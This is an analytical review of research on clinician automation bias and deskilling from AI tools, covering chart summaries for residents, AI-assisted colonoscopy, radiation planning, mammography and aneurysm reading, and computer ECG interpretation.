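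This complicates the idea that omissions are harder to find. Every clinician in the study by Bedi and colleagues had to read the source, and someone reading the source can notice a missing fact about as easily as a false one. Omissions are probably most dangerous when the reader starts from the summary and opens the chart only to check particular sentences.

Experience may help doctors catch false statements, but the evidence from AI summaries is very limited. In another study, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that five removed the invented treatment, and that the one who left it in was the least experienced.

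### Whether readers still open the chart

Very few researchers have studied whether clinicians who have a summary still read the record. The best evidence from real clinics is one survey question at NYU Langone, where five of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. The true number could be higher, since clinicians may not like to admit this and had used the tool for only a month when surveyed.

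Among the 17 clinicians with complete data, Silberlust and colleagues found that average chart-review time fell only slightly, from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The six clinicians who had been spending well over three minutes per visit saved an average of 49 seconds, while the other 11 saved an average of one second. The quicker reviewers may have had little reading left to skip. The larger drop among the slower ones could be partly regression to the mean, and the study had no control group.

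Review time is also a poor measure of whether clinicians verify AI summaries. A clinician might save a minute because the summary led her straight to the right note, or because she never opened the note. Careful checking can use up all the time a summary saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8 percent of the text in AI-drafted patient reports, but their review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

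The heart failure experiment by Verma and colleagues measured reliance more directly. Among its eight physicians, all attendings or fellows, those who relied more on the summary also finished faster. But they were answering questions about specific facts that the researchers had designed the summaries to contain. The experiment didn't test whether physicians would notice something nobody had asked about.

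The Duke trial of Scout used more realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion by a group of specialists. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 clinical staff, including seven attending physicians and three trainees. Each worked through ten charts, five with Scout and five with only the record. They averaged 9.7 minutes per chart without Scout and 6.0 with it. Senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer rated the Scout answers as equally accurate and somewhat more complete.

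This is a good result for the tool, and it shows that people can search less without doing worse work. But the participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding the information yourself makes you more familiar with the source, and so more confident in the answer. That familiarity resembles the mental model residents build before rounds. The researchers asked participants to verify their answers but don't report how often participants opened the linked sources. They also didn't test anyone on reviewing a chart unaided after a period of using the tool.

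Residents are already using tools like these. By the time Shah and colleagues wrote their report, 151 residents and 60 fellows had tried ChatEHR, and summaries were the most common request. At Duke, 48 of the 213 people in a three-month pilot of Scout were residents or other trainees. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions had only one question. Both hospitals logged what users asked, but neither report covers what they opened next, so we can't tell whether residents who stopped after asking for a summary went on to read the chart.

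Hospitals could check whether residents open different notes when they use AI summaries. Electronic records keep audit logs of the notes each clinician opens, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used such logs to learn which notes doctors find worth reading. A hospital could combine those logs with its summary logs and compare the notes residents open on days when they request a summary with the notes they open on other days. The comparison would need to account for differences between patients, because residents probably request summaries for their most complicated ones.

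Junior clinicians may check less than senior ones. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) logged how 16 clinicians used a tool for predicting patients' risks and supporting decisions, and found that the seniors did significantly more active verification than the juniors. Links to sources don't guarantee checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians were much less likely to resist a model's wrong answer when it came with a supporting citation.

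### Trials in progress

The largest trial of a summary tool to date excludes residents. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians either to have access to Epic's chart summaries for 90 days or to work as usual, before introducing the tool across its clinics. UCLA's page on the trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists trainees as ineligible.

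The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find reviewing a chart before a visit. They rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort, each from 0 to 100, for a total of up to 400. A copy of the registry entry from Syfrah (2026) lists further outcomes, including time spent in the chart per encounter, professional fulfillment, satisfaction with the tool, and how effective clinicians think their own preparation is. The trial began in February 2026 and was due to finish in May, but neither page gives results.

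The results won't show whether the clinicians missed anything. If chart time falls and clinicians feel less burdened, the summaries may be working well, or the clinicians may have stopped looking. Self-rated preparation is also a weak substitute for a test, because a clinician who doesn't know about an omission will feel well prepared.

The trial's version of the tool can summarize at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words). The notes on file for the median Wisconsin emergency patient were more than ten times that long. For a patient like that, the summary leaves out most of the record, and the clinician still has to decide whether to read the rest.

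Other trials have similar aims. According to *Generative AI Enters the Hospital* (2026), a conference program from the American Medical Informatics Association, the Inova health system in Virginia first tested inpatient summaries with 22 clinicians, who reported a lower workload. It is now extending the tool to 222 clinicians in random order. Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* describes a randomized comparison of usual chart review with a summary tool from the company Evidently. NYU Langone plans a randomized trial of a tool that drafts notes, and Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* lists its outcomes as note quality and time spent charting.

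### The missing experiment

These studies all measure clinicians while they have the tool or collect their opinions of it, so they can't show whether anyone is losing chart-review skill or failing to gain it. Mehri and colleagues name the effect on junior clinicians' education as a subject for future research.

A randomized trial in residents would answer the question. The researchers would recruit interns at the start of their training, to look for never-skilling, and residents who had already learned to review charts without AI, to look for deskilling. Everyone would first review a simulated chart without AI. Then, for at least six months, half would receive AI summaries for all their patients and half would receive none. Randomizing whole ward teams might be better, since residents who share patients would also share summaries, but that would require more participants.

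During those months, the researchers would use audit logs to track how much of the chart each resident read. Without these logs, a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because residents might have kept their skill despite reading less, or they might have read as much as before.

At the end, all the residents would review a new simulated chart with the tool off, and scorers who didn't know which group each resident was in would count the planted problems each one found. To test verification, everyone would then receive another chart with an AI summary containing planted omissions and unsupported statements. If the residents who had used summaries found fewer problems unaided but caught just as many errors in the summary as the others, they would have lost a skill they didn't need for checking. They might even do better on the second test, because they would have had months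 of experience with the tool's typical mistakes.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Scores on the Oregon simulation varied by about 18 percentage points around the average. With a similar spread, 50 residents in each group would give researchers about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Interns and more senior residents in Oregon differed by 12 points, so a trial of that size could probably detect a loss equivalent to most of that gap. Testing interns and senior residents separately, or randomizing by team, would require more residents, perhaps as many as in the UCLA trial.

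Finding no difference after six months wouldn't rule out a slower decline over several years. The comparison group would also be hard to keep free of AI, because residents without summaries would still read notes that colleagues had drafted with it. A hospital that has already given everyone summaries would have to take them away from half its residents. The easiest time to run the trial is when a hospital is about to introduce the tool and can't train everyone at once, as at Inova, where a random order of access already creates a temporary comparison group.

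## Experienced clinicians after months of AI help: colonoscopy and treatment planning

The colonoscopy study that Sánchez singled out as direct evidence of deskilling took place at four centers in Poland. Experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in fewer patients after the centers introduced AI than before. Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the drop.

### How colonoscopy is scored

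In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining). The doctor still steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove.

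The standard measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get colorectal cancer later. In trials, AI usually raises the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it.

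But the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Nobody knows how many adenomas a group of patients had, so a fall in the rate may mean that doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four centers in a trial of AI for cancer screening. The centers introduced the AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021. The equipment then turned it on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

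The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had finished their training and done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

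Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterward, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower afterward (odds ratio 0.69).

The rate fell at all four centers, but by very different amounts:

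| Patients with an adenoma found, AI off | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Center 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Center 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Center 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Center 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All centers | 28.4% | 22.4% |

Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors with low rates had less to lose, but acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. Without Center 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, a drop that could be due to chance in the remaining patients. The rate also fell much further among the five female doctors (from 37.5 to 22.4 percent) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2 to 22.4 percent). With so few doctors, poor results from three or four of them that winter could account for much of the change.

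### Whether the patients changed

Switching the AI on and off by date makes the AI days and the other days in the later period comparable, but it doesn't make the later patients similar to the earlier ones. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45 percent were men, up from 38 percent. Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, so the larger share of men would raise the rate and the lower age would reduce it.

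Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, although their model grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain after adjustment. Sánchez adds that the season could have affected the results, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

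A bigger disruption came on January 1, 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done on days with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that a heavier workload might have tired or rushed the doctors.

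The doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the figures suggest, or not at all, because the analysis covers only diagnostic colonoscopies and leaves out the screening work they had stopped doing. A change in patients seems a more likely explanation for the lower detection rate, since people who had been far down the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. But the rate fell for every reason for the colonoscopy, from routine follow-up to bleeding, though none of these drops was statistically significant on its own.

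The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry find fewer polyps. Shorter inspections after AI arrived would have suggested that the doctors were less thorough, perhaps because their schedules were crowded or they had got used to having help. If inspections had stayed the same length, a loss of skill at spotting polyps would be more plausible.

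Two other measures did not fall significantly. One of them, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, went from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth is proportionally the same as the drop in the detection rate, so it supports the main result more than it contradicts it, though it could be due to chance.

The number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The doctors found about 50 of these before AI and 40 after, so the margin of error is wide, ranging from a fall by half to a rise by half. The study gives no evidence that the doctors began missing the most dangerous growths, but it was too small to rule this out.

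### The days with AI on

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 percent) on days when the AI was on. That rate was higher than their 22.4 percent on days without it, but lower than their 28.4 percent before AI arrived.

A change in the doctors' skill alone doesn't easily explain this. In an earlier trial, the same AI system raised detection by a relative 20 percent or so. If the patients had been the same as before, the doctors should have reached about 34 percent with the AI on. Both results would make sense without any loss of skill if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The true unaided rate for these patients would then be about 22 percent, and the AI would add a few points.

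Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI made the doctors worse at working alone, and that the gain on AI days made up for only part of the loss. They think this could also mean that many randomized trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials used AI for some patients and may have performed worse than usual on the others. Zhou points out that testing this would require checking, in each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had also been using it at other times.

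Deskilling can explain the results on AI days only if the doctors also searched less thoroughly when the AI was on. That could have happened, since the software can only mark polyps that appear on the screen and can't help if the doctor moves the camera past a fold too quickly to see behind it. Still, a change in patients or working conditions probably explains at least part of the drop. Data from a few similar centers without AI over the same winter would have helped a lot to settle the question.

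### Lost skill or less effort

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The analysis includes an average of only 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, although the doctors would have done others that the analysis left out. He suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

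Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. But that experiment tested people while the AI was on, so it can't show whether the habit continues when they work without it. The studies in which wrong suggestions mislead radiologists reading mammograms have the same limitation.

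Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, worry that doctors using AI end up "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". They recommend that trainees have regular sessions with the AI off. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practice that part less and focus more on the rest. A doctor might put less effort into scanning each frame for polyps and more into making sure the camera covers the whole lining.

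They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is off or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Their account would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas if the doctors were concentrating on the growths that mattered most. But the study didn't measure where the doctors directed their attention, so it offers no direct evidence that they shifted it.

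In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses and ask for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine". They are claiming much less than that AI makes doctors worse.

A missed adenoma harms the patient equally whether the doctor had lost a skill or was paying less attention, but the cause matters to hospitals. Attention might recover within days once doctors know they are working without AI, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

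### Later studies of unaided detection

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors from 2021 through 2023 at a single Japanese center that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. There were 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary* (2026). The analysis covers 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, and the researchers matched patients in the two groups on known characteristics.

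Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25 percent neither improved nor got worse. Three years is much longer than the Polish study, but over that time doctors could also improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the result as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also misreports the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

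Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with tiny, harmless growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues say the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about two centimeters across, so AI was unlikely to make much difference to whether doctors saw them. They think the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching missed. If so, the study is also weaker evidence on deskilling.

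The closest thing to a direct test is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and included 5,013 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimeters or larger.

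The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Three of them did better after AI than before it, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors did not decline significantly either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found higher unaided detection among three beginners who had trained with AI than among three who had not.

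Pedersen and colleagues think their result may differ from the Polish study's because they tested doctors after removing the AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If switching back and forth makes doctors careless on the days without AI, the effect might wear off once the AI is removed permanently.

However, the trial can't rule out a loss of skill in experienced doctors. Given its margin of error, their unaided rate could have fallen by as much as five points, nearly the size of the Polish drop. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, where a decline would be most likely if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small growths. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and rarely used it. If so, those doctors were unlikely to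 become dependent on it.

### Better results with the AI on

The largest study of AI in colonoscopy found a clear benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. The health system randomly chose 42 facilities to receive AI devices between October 2022 and February 2023, and 97 others served as controls. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others.

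The control facilities make this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. If something had changed across the whole health system, such as the kind of patients it referred, the rate would probably have moved at both groups of facilities. The gain was similar whether doctors had started with low or high rates.

But the Veterans study doesn't show whether the doctors' unaided skill changed, because it compares doctors without AI to doctors who have it. If the AI added eight points to the detection rate while the doctors' own detection fell by three, the facility would still see a gain of five points, about what the study found. Dominitz and colleagues write that the effect on skill "remains undetermined".

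The researchers couldn't look for an answer in their existing data either, because they had no record of which colonoscopies were done without the AI. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026), about three-quarters said they used the AI in more than 80 percent of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. A quarter said they were worried about relying on it too much.

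Doctors in the Veterans facilities did better with AI than they had before it arrived, whereas the Polish doctors did slightly worse. This makes it less likely that AI normally erodes doctors' skills so much that they perform worse even while using it, and more likely that something else changed in Poland. The comparison is loose because the AI systems were different and the mostly male veterans had far more adenomas.

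According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), an editorial published alongside the Veterans study said that AI could act as a "second pair of eyes" and reduce human error, but that trainees could also come to depend on it, hiding their lack of skill until the AI was taken away. Dominitz compares the AI to blind-spot indicators in cars, which might make drivers worse at checking for themselves but might still prevent accidents overall.

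The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. That is a reasonable decision on this evidence, but researchers can no longer use facilities without AI as a comparison. They would have to turn the devices off to find out how the doctors' own skill has changed. Hospitals that give all their clinicians AI summaries will face the same problem.

### A year of AI in radiation planning

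Planning radiation treatment resembles chart review more than spotting polyps does. A team must decide how to deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumor while sparing the healthy organs around it. Several plans can be acceptable for the same patient, and choosing among them takes judgment.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying a North American hospital system as it began using AI to plan radiation treatment. They reported the study in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a paper for CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. The software drafted a plan, which staff could review and adjust. The 42 participants, across five sites, included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff explained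 their thinking aloud as they worked.

By the hospital's usual measures, planning was 15 percent faster with the AI and the plans were slightly better. But some staff began to feel they were getting worse at the job. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan. A physicist said all the AI's suggestions had started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.

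The researchers also found that one dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four possible plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without AI. They succeeded, but it took them longer than it used to.

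This last exercise comes closest in the study to measuring unaided performance, but it isn't strong evidence. Ehsan and colleagues call it informal, give no times, and hadn't tested the same people before the AI arrived. The reporting is also careless in places. The paper quotes a 13th and a 14th physicist but lists only 12 participants.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how people's work has changed. A dosimetrist knows whether she still compares several plans, and the researchers could watch her do it. People are less reliable judges of how much skill they have lost. Planning by hand may feel slow just because the AI is fast. When one dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the AI, she may partly have meant that the caseload was too large for anyone to plan by hand.

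Some participants also had reasons to emphasize the harm. They were afraid that managers would see them as expensive supervisors for the AI, and they discussed using records of their work to show that the hospital still needed them. The researchers talked with them about skill loss repeatedly over the year, which may have made them more likely to notice it or to describe ordinary bad days as skill loss. Self-reports can also understate the harm, because people may lose a skill without realizing it. The administrators saw only good numbers, and one asked what the problem was.

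Not everyone relied on the AI equally. One senior oncologist ignored its plans for patients with unusual anatomy, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even on difficult cases. A few people found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another had a rule that after approving three plans in a row without changes, they should do a review with the AI off. One team bet coffees on who could best predict the AI's output before running it. Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether any of this preserved people's skills, but the betting game is interesting because it makes people form their own view before they see the AI's.

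After staff raised concerns, the researchers also added a display that showed how colleagues had handled earlier cases and why. In workshops and interviews, participants said that seeing others overrule the AI made them less likely to accept its plans automatically, but nobody measured whether they caught more bad plans.

### How far this carries over to charts

Spotting a polyp is a visual task that takes seconds. A laboratory then confirms whether the growth was an adenoma, and the recorded result can be used to score the doctor, so a colonoscopy center can notice when its detection rate falls by six points. Chart review is much slower, and there is usually no laboratory test to reveal that a resident missed the ibuprofen in the medication log, so a similar decline in chart review on a hospital ward would probably go unnoticed.

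AI also takes away less practice in colonoscopy than it could in chart review. With the detection software on, a doctor still has to guide the camera through the whole bowel and watch the video. A clinician with a summary can skip the notes altogether, as the physicians in the heart failure experiment did for most questions. If boxes on a screen can make experienced doctors less attentive, summaries could plausibly have a larger effect. The radiation planners are a closer match to clinicians using summaries, because the AI gave them a finished draft and some stopped working through the alternatives.

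Even a brief lapse in attention matters during a colonoscopy, because a doctor who misses a polyp as the camera passes may not get another chance to see it. A clinician reviewing a chart can reread a note, so a small loss of concentration might do less damage there, provided the clinician has time and sees a reason to look again.

If the Polish drop was real but came from reduced effort, a similar drop could happen within weeks of a hospital introducing summaries. Clinicians used to half-page summaries might skim the chart when the summary was unavailable, even though they still knew how to read it properly. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who also commented for the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyberattack could suddenly leave doctors without AI they have come to rely on. Performance could be much worse on the first day of an outage than a month later, so a study that waited for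 clinicians to readjust, as the Norwegian one may have done, could miss the most dangerous period.

Hospitals could copy the Polish arrangement by turning summaries off on randomly chosen days. They would need to start collecting data well before introducing the summaries and find something to count in place of adenomas. They could count how often pharmacists have to correct a drug dose that was wrong for the patient's kidneys. Most of the Oregon trainees missed this kind of error, but this measure would cover only a small part of chart review.

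## Whether expertise protects against wrong computer output

A clinician's loss of skill makes computer errors more dangerous only if skilled clinicians catch errors that unskilled ones miss. The fall in unaided detection in Poland doesn't show whether those doctors had also become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Researchers have studied whether expertise helps by giving doctors computer output with deliberate errors. In most of these experiments experience helped, but even very experienced doctors accepted many of the errors.

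### Mammograms with planted errors

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for the patient. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the product didn't exist and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

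| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions, very experienced radiologists rated an average of between five and six correctly, and inexperienced ones two or three. That is a real advantage, but small for a decade of extra practice. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says the team expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers and was surprised that the experts were affected too.

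When the AI's suggestions were right, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well. Radiologists with five months of experience would not normally match those with almost 11 years, so the suggestions were probably making up the difference. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore check its radiologists' accuracy without detecting that some were much weaker than others.

Confidence may explain part of the gap. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median rating of two out of ten. Someone with those beliefs would reasonably follow the system.

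Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, an important limitation that the researchers acknowledge. So we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misread anyway, or how much the correct suggestions raised their scores on the others. The drop from 82.3 to 45.5 percent probably overstates how much a wrong suggestion lowers an expert's accuracy. Some of the experts' advantage on those 12 may also come from reading mammograms better rather than from resisting bad advice better.

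The error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out, and no patient depended on the answers. He reviews a Swedish trial of real AI support that randomized almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is evidence of what readers do when the AI is wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often patients are harmed. The high error rate could even have made the readers more careful than usual, because someone who catches a tool making several mistakes in an afternoon has more reason to doubt it than someone whose tool is wrong once a month.

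A smaller study from Milan did have radiologists read without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists worked first without AI, then with a real AI, and then with the AI plus heatmaps of the areas it had relied on. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category.

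With the AI alone, and its recommendation visible from the start, the radiologists followed 36.1 percent of the altered recommendations. The two least experienced followed 41.7 percent, which works out to 25 of 60 cases, and the two most experienced followed 30.0 percent, or 18 of 60. A difference of seven cases among four people is weak evidence that experience protects against wrong output, though it is in the same direction as the larger study's result.

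The overall figure fell to 17.8 percent when readers had heatmaps. The heatmap session came last, however, so some of the improvement may be due to the readers' growing familiarity with the images or the AI.

### False alarms and missed findings

The strongest evidence that expertise protects against wrong computer output comes from a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened artery walls) on 20 scans. They read each scan twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm.

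Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3 percent when they could see the AI's false marks. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent. Among very experienced readers, it was 63.3 percent with or without the marks.

So the experts appear to have been fully protected. But each group made only 30 readings of these scans in each condition, and the total could have stayed the same because some readings got better while others got worse.

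Without AI, the least and most experienced readers had cleared exactly the same share of these scans, so by this measure they were equally good at recognizing a harmless variation. The experts' only advantage was in sticking to their view when the AI disagreed. If that holds more widely, how well someone performs unaided is an imperfect guide to how well they will verify a computer's output.

Experts seem to be less well protected when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The drop is large, although the study had few readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

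The same readers raised few false alarms in response to false marks, even though they spent less time looking (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Experts can examine a marked area and reject it, but an unmarked cancer gives them nothing specific to check, and readers who see no marks may search less.

A cancer that the AI fails to mark on a mammogram is like an omission in a summary. If anything, the radiologists were better placed to notice what was missed than a clinician with a summary, because they had the whole image in front of them.

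### ECGs with a printed interpretation

Doctors have worked with computer-written interpretations for much longer in cardiology. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers began writing software to interpret these tracings in the 1950s, and it is now standard on ECG machines. The software measures the waves, compares them with criteria for various conditions, and prints a conclusion beside the tracing. A doctor is then supposed to read the tracing and confirm or correct the conclusion.

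This is the closest older parallel to an AI summary displayed with its source. The main difference is that its source is a single page, so a doctor can check the entire tracing in a minute or two. If doctors often miss errors even then, they are unlikely to catch most errors in a summary of several hundred notes.

Reading ECGs is a skill that takes years to develop. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which median accuracy was 42 percent for medical students and 74.9 percent for cardiologists. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* includes a study in which accuracy rose with training, from 73.3 percent in the first year of residency to 77.8 in the second, 84.4 in the third, and 93.3 among experts. The tests differed in difficulty, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly,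 but they show that residents still have a lot to learn and that even cardiologists misread many ECGs.

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, had thirty internal medicine residents read some ECGs with the computer printout and some without. On balance the printout helped, raising the share of findings they identified correctly from 48.9 percent to 55.4 percent.

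Residents who saw an incorrect printout agreed with its error 67.7 percent of the time. Residents who read the same kind of tracing without the printout made the same error 34.6 percent of the time. About half of the apparent deference was therefore residents and software making the same mistake on a difficult tracing, and the printout accounted for the other half. The study by Dratsch and colleagues did not include this comparison.

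A wrong printout can also do harm without changing how a doctor reads the tracing. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 internal and emergency medicine residents heard a short case, read one ECG and chose a treatment. Each took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had a printout that wrongly reported acute ischemia (too little blood reaching part of the heart muscle), and the rest had no printout.

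The two groups interpreted the ECG in much the same way. Yet 30 percent of the residents with the wrong printout recommended revascularization, compared with 10 percent of the others. This procedure restores blood flow through narrowed or blocked arteries. Even among residents who had read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54 percent of those with the printout recommended the procedure, compared with 25 percent of those without it. The printout may have made them more certain of a diagnosis they would otherwise have treated as tentative.

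The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could be specific to that case. But the result suggests that testing only interpretation would underestimate the harm. A resident with a misleading summary might describe the creatinine trend correctly at rounds and still propose the treatment that the summary implied.

Neither of these studies compared residents with more senior doctors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* does give some evidence of how often qualified doctors correct the software in practice. It covers 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them, and the primary care physicians failed to correct 36 of these errors. As a result, 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

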